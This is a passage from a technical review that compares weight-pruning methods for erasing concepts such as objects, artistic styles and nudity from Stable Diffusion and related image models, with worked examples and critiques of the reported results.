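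Liao and colleagues want to teach the model a new subject, such as a user's own pet, while changing as few weights as possible. They select the weights that score highly on every image of the pet, then drop any that also score highly on all of 20 varied prompts. This removes only weights used for nearly every kind of image. A weight that helps draw dogs of all kinds stays in the selection because it won't score highly on a prompt about a building. That may be acceptable if the weight will be retrained, but zeroing it would damage the model's images of all dogs. *ConceptPrune* and *Forget-It-All* instead compare matched concept and base prompts.

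### Prompt pairs

The two methods use nearly the same templates, and *ConceptPrune* has an additional one for gender.

| Target | Concept prompt | Base prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a golf ball on the table | a table |
| Artistic style | a cat in the style of Van Gogh | a cat |
| Nudity | a photo of a naked woman | a photo of a woman |
| Gender | a photo of a man | a photo of a woman |

Both groups vary the rest of the prompt so that a weight is less likely to be selected just for responding to one scene. Chavhan and colleagues combine each artist with 20 everyday subjects, such as cats and bottles, and most of the objects with 12 settings. Deng and colleagues list 30 places, including a clubhouse and a waterfall, but say that five well-chosen places are enough for each concept.

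Chavhan and colleagues also fix the random seed, so both prompts in a pair start from the same grid of noise. Because Stable Diffusion produces a different picture from each grid, scores from separate seeds would also reflect accidental differences in layout. The shared seed helps most at the first denoising step, when the grids are identical and only the text differs. After that, the grids start to become different pictures, and a difference in scores can come from the pictures as well as the prompts.

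Even with the same seed, the golf-ball pair doesn't isolate golf balls. Only one prompt describes an object in the foreground, so a weight that helps to draw any small foreground object, such as an apple, will respond to the difference. Similarly, weights used for all dogs should respond to the difference between "an English springer in a park" and "a park", as they would with an empty base prompt. Chavhan and colleagues found that removing English springers also removed a few related breeds. That fits this explanation, though similar breeds might share weights so closely that no prompt pair could separate them. Using "a dog in a park" as the base prompt would at least cancel out what dogs have in common.

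The style pair is better matched because both prompts include a cat. But "a cat" often produces something like a photograph, so the pair also contrasts paintings with photographs, and some of the selected weights may respond to paintings in general. Only one word changes in the nudity pair.

In the gender pair, the base prompt contains an alternative to the concept instead of leaving it out. Chavhan and colleagues used this pair to find "male" weights, and swapped the two prompts to find "female" ones. They tested the pruned models on 35 professions, and CLIP classified the person's gender as reversed in 87 percent of cases on average. However, reversing gender took more weights and more denoising steps than any other concept in their paper. In some of the failures the person disappeared from the picture, which shows that even a closely matched pair had selected weights that the model needs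 to draw people.

Comparing prompts with and without a concept doesn't fully isolate that concept, and two later methods correct for this. RASteer (2026), which changes the network's activations during image generation rather than its weights, computes the average difference in activation between the paired prompts. It does the same for each concept to be kept, then removes the part of the target concept's difference that overlaps with the others. Adding a sensitive word to a prompt also changes the model's attention to unrelated words, so OrthoEraser (2026) measures that change and filters it out when choosing a layer. ConceptPrune makes neither correction. Forget-It-All spares weights shared by many of the concepts on the removal list, but it doesn't use a list of concepts to keep.

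### ConceptPrune's rule

At each denoising step, Chavhan and colleagues compute two Wanda scores for every weight in FFN-2, $S^{*}_{ij}$ from the concept prompts and $S_{ij}$ from the base prompts. They select the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$ if

$$S^{*}_{ij}\ \text{is in the top } k\% \text{ of row } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad S^{*}_{ij} > S_{ij}.$$

They do this for the first 10 of 50 steps, and the final mask includes every weight that qualifies at any of those 10 steps.

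The comparison with the base prompt is there to reject weights that matter for any cat, but it is a blunt filter. Both scores contain the same factor $|W_{ij}|$, which cancels, leaving

$$\|h^{*}_{j}\| > \|h_{j}\|,$$

where $h^{*}_j$ and $h_j$ are the values of hidden neuron $j$ on the concept and base prompts. All the weights leaving a hidden neuron therefore pass or fail together. The ranking then determines which of them enter the mask.

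The comparison also sets no minimum difference, so a hidden neuron that is 0.1 percent more active with Van Gogh in the prompt passes, as does one that is three times as active. Any change of wording changes the activity of most neurons slightly, and if neurons unrelated to the concept become more active as often as they become less active, about half of them will pass. The comparison would then remove only about half of the general-purpose weights that the ranking had selected.

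Ranking within rows comes from Wanda, where it gives every row an equal quota and so prevents any output from losing too many of its inputs. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. It was 7.26 when they ranked weights within each row and 7.95 when they ranked them across the whole layer. They found no such advantage in image classifiers and suggest that it may be unique to language models. *ConceptPrune* keeps the equal quotas but cuts from the top of the ranking, so every output, including those unrelated to Van Gogh, can lose up to $k$ percent of its strongest connections at each scored step.

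Chavhan and colleagues chose $k$ by trying values from 0.5 to 5 percent and comparing how well each removed the concept and preserved other images. For Van Gogh, 2 and 2.5 percent gave the best balance. They used 2 percent for all five artists and all the Imagenette objects, 1 percent with 9 steps for nudity, and 5 percent with 20 steps for gender.

The final masks cover 1 to 3 percent of the FFN-2 weights. Ten steps at 2 percent each could cover up to 20 percent if every step selected different weights. So either the steps select mostly the same weights, or the comparison with the base prompt removes most of the candidates.

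### Forget-It-All's rule

Deng and colleagues start from their own score, which multiplies Wanda's by a cosine. They compute it for a number of concept and base prompts at each step and combine the results into what they call contrastive concept saliency:

$$S_{t,ij} = \max(0,\ \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b).$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the weight's average scores on the concept and base prompts, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation on the base prompts. A weight's saliency is positive only if the concept raises its average score by more than $\sigma_b$. For example, if a weight averages 5 on the base prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its saliency is positive only if it averages above 6 on the concept prompts. An average of 8 would give it a saliency of 2.

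Apart from the margin, this rule also differs from *ConceptPrune*'s in how it ranks weights. *ConceptPrune* ranks them by their total score on the concept prompts and uses the base prompts only to reject some of them. *Forget-It-All* ranks them by the increase in score from the base prompts to the concept prompts, so a weight that matters greatly for every picture has no advantage unless it matters even more when the concept is present.

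Deng and colleagues describe the increases that survive as statistically significant, but whether they are depends on the number of samples. Suppose a weight doesn't respond to the concept and its scores vary independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$, around the same average on both kinds of prompt. With 10 samples of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/10}$, or about $0.45\sigma$, so the margin of $\sigma$ is about 2.2 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, about 1.3 percent of such weights will pass by chance at a given step, which isn't negligible for a method that later selects 0.7 to 3 percent of the weights in a layer. With 50 samples, the margin is five standard deviations and almost none would pass. Using the same seeds for both kinds of prompt would also reduce false positives, because much of the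 variation would be shared.

The next stage combines the denoising steps. Deng and colleagues don't simply add up the saliencies, because a weight that spikes briefly could outrank one that responds throughout. They average two quantities instead:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{t,ij} \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{t,ij} > \tau_t\right].$$

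One measure is the average strength of a weight's response over $T$ steps. The other is the proportion of steps at which the weight's response is among the strongest in its layer. The threshold for this, $\tau_t$, is usually set so that 5 percent of weights exceed it.

The formula adds a raw score to a proportion. The proportion lies between 0 and 1, but the size of the raw score depends on the scale of the layer's weights and activations. Suppose one weight has a saliency of 10 at one step out of ten and zero at the others, while another has a steady 0.5 that clears the threshold at every step. The first has an average strength of 1 and a frequency of 0.1, which gives 0.55. The second gets 0.75 and ranks higher, as Deng and colleagues intend. If every activation in the layer were ten times as large, the totals would be 5.05 and 3.0, and the first would rank higher. The equal coefficients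 of one half therefore don't guarantee that strength and frequency have equal influence. Frequency almost entirely determines the ranking in a layer with small scores, where strength only separates weights with equal frequencies, but it hardly matters in a layer with large scores.

Finally, Deng and colleagues select only the weights whose $A_{ij}$ is in both the top fraction $r_2$ of its row and the top fraction $r_2$ of the whole layer. The row ranking prevents a few outputs from supplying all the selected weights, and the layer ranking excludes weights that rank high in their row only because the row's other values are low. Unlike in *ConceptPrune*, a row may have no selected weights even when some of its weights respond to the concept.

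### A small example

Suppose a layer has four hidden neurons, A to D, three outputs, and only positive weights. The activities in this table are made up to show where the two rules disagree.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on base prompts | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Activity on concept prompts | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation on base prompts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight to output 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
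| Weight to output 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight to output 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Neuron A is highly active in every picture. B and D respond strongly to the concept, though D is less active overall, and C becomes less active when the concept is present. Both selection rules use Wanda's score, the weight times the activity, at a single denoising step and select the top 25 percent, so that only the rules differ.

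In the next table, each cell gives the score on the concept prompts, which *ConceptPrune* ranks, followed by the contrastive saliency, which Forget-It-All ranks.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 5.5 / 0 | 6.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 0 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Output 2 | 11.0 / 0 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 0 | 4.5 / 2.25 |
| Output 3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.15 |

*ConceptPrune* takes the highest score in each row, so its candidates are B for output 1, A for output 2 and C for output 3. It then rejects C, which is less active on the concept prompts than on the base prompts, but keeps A because its activity rose from 10 to 11. The mask therefore contains one weight that responds strongly to the concept and one that is used for every picture.

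Under Forget-It-All's rule, A has a saliency of zero because its rise of 1 is smaller than its standard deviation of 2. The highest saliencies in each row belong to B for output 1 (3.0), D for output 2 (2.25) and B for output 3 (0.3). The top 25 percent of the layer is three weights out of twelve, the ones with 3.0, 2.25 and 1.5. Only the weights with 3.0 and 2.25 are in both sets, so the mask contains B for output 1 and D for output 2. (With a single step, the frequency term doesn't change the order, since it only adds to the weights that already have the highest saliency.)

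Both rules cut two weights and agree on one. For output 2, *ConceptPrune* cuts the connection from A but misses the one from D, whose activity tripled. In a real layer with thousands of inputs per row, $k$ would include many weights from neurons like D, but also many from neurons like A. In Liao and colleagues' count of cross-attention weights, about half score highly on every prompt.

### Which denoising steps to score

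Both methods need only the early part of generation. Deng and colleagues define their average over all steps, but report that scoring the first 10 of 50 steps is enough in most cases.

Chavhan and colleagues tried every cut-off from 1 to 15 steps on two concepts, Van Gogh's style and parachutes, and judged the images by eye. With too few steps, the mask missed some of the weights behind the concept. Beyond 10 steps, image quality got noticeably worse. They conclude that styles and objects form early and that details come later.

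The damage from scoring more steps may come from pruning more weights, rather than from anything special about the later steps. *ConceptPrune* joins the steps with OR, so each additional step can add weights to the mask but never remove any, and scoring 15 steps prunes at least as many weights as scoring 10. One could separate the two explanations by lowering $k$ as the number of steps rises, so that the mask stays the same size, or by scoring steps 11 to 20 alone.

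Another problem is that one of *ConceptPrune*'s reasons for choosing the early steps relies on a citation that supports nearly the opposite choice. *ConceptPrune* cites *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* (2023), a method for making diffusion models smaller, for the claim that earlier timesteps concern local features such as edges and colors. There, "earlier" means low noise levels, which come at the end of generation. *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* finds larger gradients at those levels than at high noise levels, and it leaves many of the noisiest steps out of its importance estimate because their gradients obscure the useful ones. *ConceptPrune* scores only the noisiest steps. The experiment with cut-offs doesn't depend on this citation.

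Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, give better evidence about when different aspects of an image take shape. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. From activations during the first step, they could predict roughly where each object would appear in the finished picture, before any sign of it was visible in the model's output. Strengthening or suppressing individual features could move objects early in the run. In the middle, it could still change the style but not the layout, and near the end it changed only fine texture.

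This supports scoring the first 10 steps for objects, but not directly for styles, because the middle of a 50-step run is around step 25, well outside the scored range. Yet both pruning methods remove Van Gogh's style using early scores, most likely because a weight pruned for its score at step 5 is also missing at step 25. Early scores are sufficient if the weights that respond to "Van Gogh" at the start are largely the ones that produce the brushwork later, and the success of the pruning suggests that enough of them are.

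### Samples, rankings and fractions

Deng and colleagues varied several parts of their selection rule to see which ones matter. The number of samples hardly does, and even the 10 used in the experiments seem to be more than the method needs:

| Samples per prompt type | Forgetting accuracy, ten objects (%) | Exposed body regions on I2P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 36 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 33 |
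| 10 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 32 |

The CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed between 29.49 and 29.56 in the object test, so using few samples didn't noticeably harm ordinary generation either. Wanda also needs few samples. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.66 when pruned using one text sequence, compared with 7.26 using 128.

If Deng and colleagues take the standard deviation over samples, the margin $\sigma_b$ disappears when there is only one sample, and the rule reduces to a difference between two scores. With one sample, the method still removed nearly everything it targeted. Ranking by the increase therefore seems to account for most of the effect, and the margin seems to add little, at least as measured by removal and CLIP scores. The margin is meant to protect general-purpose weights, so a test on classes meant to stay would be more informative.

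The comparison of rankings has a stranger result.

| Ranking | Forgetting accuracy, ten objects (%) | CLIP score, objects | Exposed body regions on I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| By row only | 2.4 | 29.67 | 42 |
| By layer only | 2.8 | 29.82 | 49 |
| Both | 1.9 | 29.46 | 32 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that combining the two sets works best. The combined set contains only weights that are in both, so at the same fraction $r_2$ its mask for a concept can't be larger than either of the others. Yet the combined mask removed more of the concept and lowered the CLIP score slightly, which one would expect from cutting more weights rather than fewer.

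Deng and colleagues don't explain this. They may have adjusted $r_2$ separately for each ranking. In the ten-object test, larger masks also overlap more, and the method spares weights that appear in most masks. But those are fewer than 1 percent of the selected weights in the standard setting. The additional weights may also include some that suppress the concept, so a larger selection would undo part of its own effect.

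The differences for objects are also concentrated in a few classes. Golf balls had a forgetting accuracy of 4.8 percent with the combined ranking and 10.5 percent with the ranking by layer alone, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap between the two averages. For French horns, the ranking by layer alone did better than the combined ranking (1.7 compared with 2.9 percent). The results for explicit content favor the combined ranking more clearly.

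The fraction $r_2$ still needs tuning. Deng and colleagues recommend 0.7 percent for seven of the ten Imagenette objects and 3 percent for parachutes, golf balls and gas pumps. They recommend 3 percent for Van Gogh, 2 percent for the other four artists and 1 percent for nudity. For a new object, they suggest starting at 1 percent and going up to 3 percent if the concept is hard to remove, which can only be determined by pruning the model, generating images and checking them.

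Deng and colleagues say their method needs minimal tuning and that departing from the recommended values won't necessarily do much harm. Searching over two or three values does take little work compared with tuning a training procedure. But the recommended fractions for objects differ by a factor of more than four, and they are for the same ten classes on which the paper reports its main results, so someone removing an untested concept with the default fraction might do worse than those results suggest. Even with the larger fraction, golf balls and gas pumps remained the hardest to remove, at 4.8 and 5.0 percent, while cassette players, churches and tench fell to zero with a fraction of 0.7 percent.

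### Removing the opposite weights

If *ConceptPrune*'s rule separates Van Gogh's style from the cat, reversing it should remove the cat and keep the style. Chavhan and colleagues tested this by pruning weights with $S^{*}_{ij} < S_{ij}$, whose hidden neurons are less active when Van Gogh is in the prompt than with the base prompt. In their sample images, the object disappeared and the style remained, the opposite of the normal rule's effect.

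They take this as evidence that the weights for a concept are disentangled from those for general image generation. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because cutting enough important weights will always destroy something, but general damage wouldn't remove the style in one case and the cat in the other.

The result is also not obvious, because both prompts contain a cat. A hidden neuron that is equally useful for painted and plain cats would be about equally active on both prompts, so tiny differences would determine whether the rule cuts it. If most of the neurons used to draw cats were like that, both versions of the rule would cut some of them, and both should damage the cat. The images suggest instead that many of these neurons become less active when the prompt also specifies a style. The comparison would then protect them for a reason that Chavhan and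 colleagues didn't build into it and that may not hold for other kinds of concept. With "a golf ball on the table", for instance, the neurons used to draw small objects should become more active.

The evidence is a few pictures, with no count of how often the objects disappeared or the style survived. There is also no control that cuts the same number of high-scoring weights at random, which would show how easily an object disappears when the weights are chosen without regard to the base prompt. The two sets of weights may also overlap. A weight can't satisfy both $S^{*}_{ij} > S_{ij}$ and the reverse at the same step, but its hidden neuron may be more active with Van Gogh at step 2 and less active at step 8. If Chavhan and colleagues also joined the reversed masks over several steps, such a weight could be in both sets.

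## Choosing which layers to prune

Forgetting accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Deng and colleagues varied the number of samples and the way of ranking weights. It rose from 1.9 percent to as much as 80.8 percent when they applied the same selection rule to other kinds of layer. The choice of layer therefore matters at least as much as the score. A score only ranks the weights within a layer, so some weights will rank highest even if no small group of them carries the concept.

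### What each layer does

Cutting a weight in FFN-2 removes one hidden neuron's contribution to one output. FFN-1 determines which patterns the hidden neurons respond to, so cutting one of its weights changes a hidden neuron's contribution to every output. Between the two layers, GEGLU multiplies one signal by another and can keep a hidden neuron's value near zero unless a particular pattern is present.

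In cross-attention, the key matrix affects where in the picture each word acts, and the value matrix affects what the word contributes there. Self-attention has the same two matrices, but their input comes from the image. The text encoder runs before the U-Net and has its own feed-forward blocks. Pruning the encoder changes the text vectors that all the cross-attention layers receive.

### Comparing layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5

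Chavhan and colleagues applied *ConceptPrune* to five kinds of layer and reported results for all but the cross-attention keys. The object column below shows averages over four Imagenette classes, and the style column shows averages over five artists.

| Pruned layer | Forgetting accuracy (%) | Preserving accuracy (%) | CLIP score on removed styles (lower is better) | Reduction in nudity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
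| FFN-2 | 2.2 | 82.8 | 26.9 | 94.1 |
| FFN-1 | 32.8 | 78.5 | 29.9 | 67.8 |
| Cross-attention values | 29.4 | 77.8 | 29.4 | 46.2 |
| Text encoder, FFN-2 | 24.0 | 62.9 | 31.1 | 9.1 |

FFN-2 ranks first in every column, but not for every concept. For Salvador Dali's style, pruning the cross-attention values worked better (27.7 compared with 29.8). Pruning the text encoder gave the most uneven results. It removed English springers almost completely, but accuracy on the preserved classes fell to 42.3 percent. When the target was tench, the fish still appeared in 39 percent of images, and the other classes were largely unharmed.

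Deng and colleagues tested six kinds of layer, removing all ten Imagenette objects at once and, separately, nudity.

| Pruned layer | Forgetting accuracy, ten objects (%) | CLIP score, objects | Exposed body regions on I2P | CLIP score, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 31.42 | 743 | 31.34 |
| FFN-2 | 1.9 | 29.46 | 32 | 31.18 |
| FFN-1 | 7.0 | 27.82 | 56 | 30.50 |
| Cross-attention keys | 38.9 | 29.74 | 126 | 31.40 |
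| Cross-attention values | 73.4 | 30.83 | 240 | 31.80 |
| Self-attention keys | 78.4 | 30.72 | 205 | 31.70 |
| Self-attention values | 80.8 | 30.91 | 190 | 32.00 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that pruning FFN-2 gives the most effective forgetting with minimal loss of quality. Their results support the claim about forgetting well, but FFN-2 has the second-lowest CLIP score in the object test, above only FFN-1. Attention layers score higher partly because pruning them changed the model so little that it still draws golf balls. In the nudity test, pruning any of the attention layers gave a higher CLIP score than the unedited model's, so differences of half a point are probably a poor measure of image quality.

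For nudity, pruning cross-attention values reduced the total number of exposed regions by two thirds, but detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 45. Pruning the other layers also increased these detections, though only to 8 for FFN-2. Deng and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the pruned weights may have been suppressing such images.

The two groups disagree about cross-attention keys. Chavhan and colleagues found that pruning the keys distorted objects and textures, so they left out those results. In Deng and colleagues' object test, pruning the keys gave a slightly higher CLIP score than pruning FFN-2. Both could be right, because a distorted church can still match the caption "a church". FID would be more likely to reflect the damage, but neither layer comparison includes it.

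ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All also get very different results from pruning cross-attention values. Forgetting accuracy for parachutes was 32.0 percent with ConceptPrune and 92.7 percent with Forget-It-All, compared with 93.5 percent for the unedited model. A smaller mask is unlikely to be the reason, because Forget-It-All's recommended fraction for parachutes is larger than ConceptPrune's. The selection rule seems to strongly affect how much of a concept pruning can remove from cross-attention.

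### Is the comparison fair to the other layers?

Pruning the same percentage of each layer type removes different numbers of weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 16 FFN-2 matrices contain about 50 million weights and the 16 cross-attention value matrices about 10 million, so pruning 2 percent removes about a million weights from FFN-2 and about 190,000 from the value matrices. This difference can't fully explain why pruning some layers works better than pruning others, since FFN-1 has twice as many weights as FFN-2 but does worse, and the cross-attention keys and values are the same size but differ by 34 points in Deng and colleagues' object test. Still, neither group reports tuning the sparsity separately for each layer.

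Chavhan and colleagues report a sparsity of 2 percent for their style and nudity comparison. But the 94.1 percent reduction for FFN-2 matches their main nudity result, for which they list a sparsity of 1 percent. Either one of these figures is wrong or FFN-2 was pruned at a different sparsity from the other layers. The gap between 94.1 and 67.8 is large enough that the discrepancy probably doesn't change the order.

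The scoring rules also suit FFN-2 better. Chavhan and colleagues measured how active each layer's inputs were on concept and base prompts, averaged over the denoising steps, and plotted the top 1 percent. The average activity differed clearly between the two kinds of prompt in FFN-2, but not in FFN-1 or the cross-attention values. A likely reason is that Stable Diffusion normalizes the vectors that enter FFN-1, and CLIP normalizes the text vectors, so if a concept makes some entries larger, others must shrink. The hidden values that enter FFN-2 have no such constraint. The text vectors stay the same throughout generation, so scoring ten steps instead of one adds no information about the cross-attention keys and values.

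Concepts can still be present in cross-attention. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examines the output of one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through generation, for ten concepts such as horse, pony and castle. Each concept appeared in the same 50 prompt templates, and the outputs formed a separate cluster for each concept when projected onto two dimensions. A pony and a castle can produce different patterns of activity even if the overall amount is the same. Wanda's score measures only the amount, so it can miss a concept that is present in the layer.

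### Zeroing and rewriting cross-attention

Many researchers who remove or add concepts work in cross-attention, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of this apparent conflict comes from how later papers describe earlier ones. Mansi and colleagues describe SalUn as finding neurons in cross-attention, but Fan and colleagues define its mask over the weights of the whole model, and Chavhan and colleagues list it as training the full denoiser. SalUn is therefore not evidence that concepts are located in cross-attention.

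*Cones* searches only attention layers. Liu and colleagues zero about 1.3 percent of the attention weights to make one new subject appear. The search isn't limited to cross-attention, since they use a self-attention layer to illustrate how little two subjects overlap. *Cones* shows that zeroing attention weights can add a specific subject, but removing that subject may require zeroing different weights.

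TRuST provides the most direct test, because Mansi and colleagues tried zeroing the cross-attention neurons they had identified before deciding to retrain them. Zeroing 23 neurons for Van Gogh removed the style but also damaged unrelated images, including pictures of a realistic man. When they zeroed 14 neurons for dogs, the model could still draw dogs, and they conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network.

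Fourteen is also very few compared with the roughly one million weights that *ConceptPrune* can remove, so the experiment doesn't show that zeroing more of cross-attention would fail. It is also unclear whether they counted single weights, because their threshold would normally select many thousands of those from matrices this large. They may have switched off larger units.

Retraining worked much better. TRuST reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9 to 0.11 percent while changing only selected cross-attention weights. In Deng and colleagues' main object test, UCE, an earlier method that recalculates cross-attention weights with a formula, also outperformed zeroing. UCE reduced forgetting accuracy on the ten objects to 8.6 percent, whereas zeroing selected weights in the same kind of layer left it at 38.9 percent for keys and 73.4 percent for values. However, changing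 cross-attention doesn't guarantee success. Forget-Me-Not and MACE also train cross-attention, but they left forgetting accuracy at 71.9 and 78.2 percent.

A small example shows why rewriting can succeed where zeroing fails. Suppose text vectors have two entries, with "golf ball" as (1, 1) and "church" as (1, −1), and one output of the value matrix has the weights (3, 1). The output is 4 for golf balls and 2 for churches. The goal is to bring the first to 0 without changing the second.

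| Weights | Output for "golf ball" | Output for "church" |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), original | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1), first zeroed | 1 | −1 |
| (3, 0), second zeroed | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0), both zeroed | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1), rewritten | 0 | 2 |

No choice of weights to zero works, because both words use both entries, but rewriting the weights solves the problem exactly. Real text vectors have 768 entries, but every word still uses most of them, which fits Liao and colleagues' finding that about half of the high-scoring cross-attention weights are the same for every prompt. If a hidden neuron in a feed-forward block is active for golf balls and nearly inactive for churches, zeroing its outgoing weights in FFN-2 removes its contribution to golf balls with little effect on churches.

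The two groups of methods therefore mostly address different problems. FFN-2 is the best layer found so far for removing a concept by zeroing weights chosen with an activation score. Cross-attention can work well for changing how the model responds to a word if the weights can take new values. Neither result establishes where a concept is stored. The comparisons also don't cover depth, since both pruning methods use FFN-2 in all 16 blocks, with no report of whether some could be skipped.

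### SDXL

Nearly all these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. The best evidence from a later model is for SDXL, from 2023. Deng and colleagues removed the ten Imagenette objects from it at once, which reduced forgetting accuracy from 91.5 to 3.2 percent. The CLIP score fell from 31.83 to 30.46 and FID rose from 13.4 to 17.8, a noticeable loss of quality. UCE did worse on all three measures, with a forgetting accuracy of 12.6 percent, a CLIP score of 29.71 and an FID of 19.9.

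Removing nudity from SDXL did much less damage. The number of exposed body regions fell from 799 to 38, while FID rose only from 13.89 to 13.97. The damage in the object test therefore probably comes from removing ten concepts together, rather than from a general problem with pruning SDXL.

On SDXL, Chavhan and colleagues tested only artistic styles. *ConceptPrune* had a lower CLIP score than UCE for four of the five artists, with Dali again the exception. The researchers don't give the unedited model's scores or measure image quality in this test, so it is hard to tell how much of each style disappeared or what else the pruning damaged.

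Neither group reports a new comparison of layers for SDXL, which has 70 transformer blocks instead of 16. *Empty SPACE* (2026) presents a training-free method that makes cross-attention sparse. It reports that this sparsity is critical for removing concepts from large models such as SDXL, where formulas that change the weights densely often fail. UCE uses such a formula, so beating it on SDXL doesn't establish that pruning FFN-2 works better than sparsely editing cross-attention.

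### Transformer models

FLUX, released in 2024, replaces the U-Net with a transformer. As *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains, none of its blocks has a separate cross-attention layer. FLUX puts the text tokens and image patches into one sequence, and every element can attend to every other. In the first 19 blocks, text and image have their own weights but share the attention step. In the other 38, they share the weights as well. Methods that edit a U-Net's cross-attention matrices therefore have no direct equivalent to edit in FLUX.

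Words can still be linked to places in the picture. *ConceptAttention* (2025) compares the attention outputs for a concept with those for each image patch, and the resulting maps locate the concept more sharply than cross-attention maps do. But locating a concept this way doesn't make it easy to remove. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports that image generation consistently collapsed when existing retraining methods were applied directly to models such as Z-Image, which process text and image in a single stream throughout. Suppressing a word in these models also disturbs the image, because both pass through the same self-attention.

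FLUX has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion but also contains feed-forward blocks, which should make pruning easier to adapt. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) adapts *ConceptPrune* to FLUX as a baseline, using 76 feed-forward layers: 19 for images, 19 for text and 38 shared. The layers it lists correspond to FFN-1, but it may read their outputs to get the inputs of FFN-2. In the 38 shared blocks, FLUX merges FFN-2 and the output layer of attention into one matrix. FLUX also uses a simpler function than GEGLU, without the multiplication that can hold hidden values near zero. The advantage of FFN-2 in Stable Diffusion may therefore not carry over to FLUX, and these works don't compare layers there. Researchers have also pruned FLUX with masks learned through training.

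The text encoder is easier to carry over to another model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) retrains only the CLIP encoder and places it in FLUX without further training. Nudity fell by nearly half, even though FLUX also uses a second text encoder, T5, and the CLIP score on 1,000 everyday captions did not drop. The reduction in nudity is much larger than the 9.1 percent Chavhan and colleagues achieved by pruning CLIP in Stable Diffusion, although the models and tests differ. If the model is released openly, however, anyone who downloads it can undo the erasure just as easily by putting the original encoder back.

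## Combining masks for several concepts and sparing shared weights

Scoring and selection produce one mask per concept, and all the masks are defined over the same FFN-2 weights. Someone who wants to remove several concepts therefore has to decide what to do with a weight that appears in more than one mask.

### The union of masks

*ConceptPrune* zeroes every weight that appears in at least one mask. Chavhan and colleagues already join the masks from different denoising steps with OR, and for several concepts they do the same across concepts:

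$$M = M^{(1)} \lor M^{(2)} \lor \dots \lor M^{(C)}.$$

They call this a straightforward baseline and compare it with UCE, which recalculates cross-attention weights, on removing several objects at once. Forgetting accuracy was 7 percent with pruning and 4 percent with UCE. They write that pruning retained unrelated concepts better, but their evidence is a difference of 0.2 in FID (17.5 against 17.7 for UCE), and UCE had the higher CLIP score on ordinary captions (31.0 against 29.9). They also warn that removing very many objects this way may make images worse in general.

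When Deng and colleagues used *ConceptPrune* to remove all ten Imagenette classes, the CLIP score fell from 31.42 to 27.93, the lowest of the nine methods they compared. In a test that removed five classes, recognition of the other five fell to 52.4 percent.

The union of the masks never shrinks as concepts are added. If each mask covers 2 percent of a layer and the masks are statistically independent, ten of them cover 18 percent and fifty cover 64 percent. If the masks are identical, the union stays at 2 percent. Real masks fall in between. Each mask also contains some mistakes, such as general-purpose weights that happened to be slightly more active on the concept prompts, and the union includes the mistakes from every mask.

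Removing several concepts at once seems to damage ordinary image generation less when the concepts are artistic styles than when they are objects. After *ConceptPrune* removed a single artist's style, Chavhan and colleagues measured an average CLIP score of 29.9 on ordinary captions and an FID of 16.9. Deng and colleagues used the same method to remove five styles at once and measured a CLIP score of 29.8 and an FID of 18.4. The comparison is loose because the two groups ran separate tests, but one would expect the CLIP score to change this little if the five masks share many weights.

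The union is also unsuitable for removing a harmful combination of harmless concepts, such as "child drinking beer", an example from Mansi and colleagues. Joining a mask for children with a mask for beer would remove both concepts from the model. Mansi and colleagues' method instead scores the whole phrase and recomputes its mask during training.

### Counting the masks

Deng and colleagues noticed that a small group of weights responds strongly to most or all of the concepts they want to remove. They infer that these weights encode broadly useful features, call them concept-agnostic, and leave them in the model. To find them, they count how many masks contain each weight:

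$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{Mask}^{(c)}_{ij}.$$

They prune the weight if

$$0 < s_{ij} < \lceil \alpha C \rceil,$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts, $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. A weight whose count reaches $\lceil \alpha C \rceil$ stays.

"Concept-agnostic" is a slightly misleading name for these weights. A weight enters a concept's mask only if it scores higher on the concept prompts than on the base prompts. A weight that contributes equally to every picture therefore appears in no mask and has a count of zero, so the selection rule already spares it. The count protects weights that respond when the prompt adds a golf ball and also when it adds a church or a fish. For objects, many of these weights probably help to place any object in a scene, since the base prompts describe only the scene.

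The threshold behaves strangely for short lists:

| Concepts to remove | Threshold at α = 0.6 | Threshold at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

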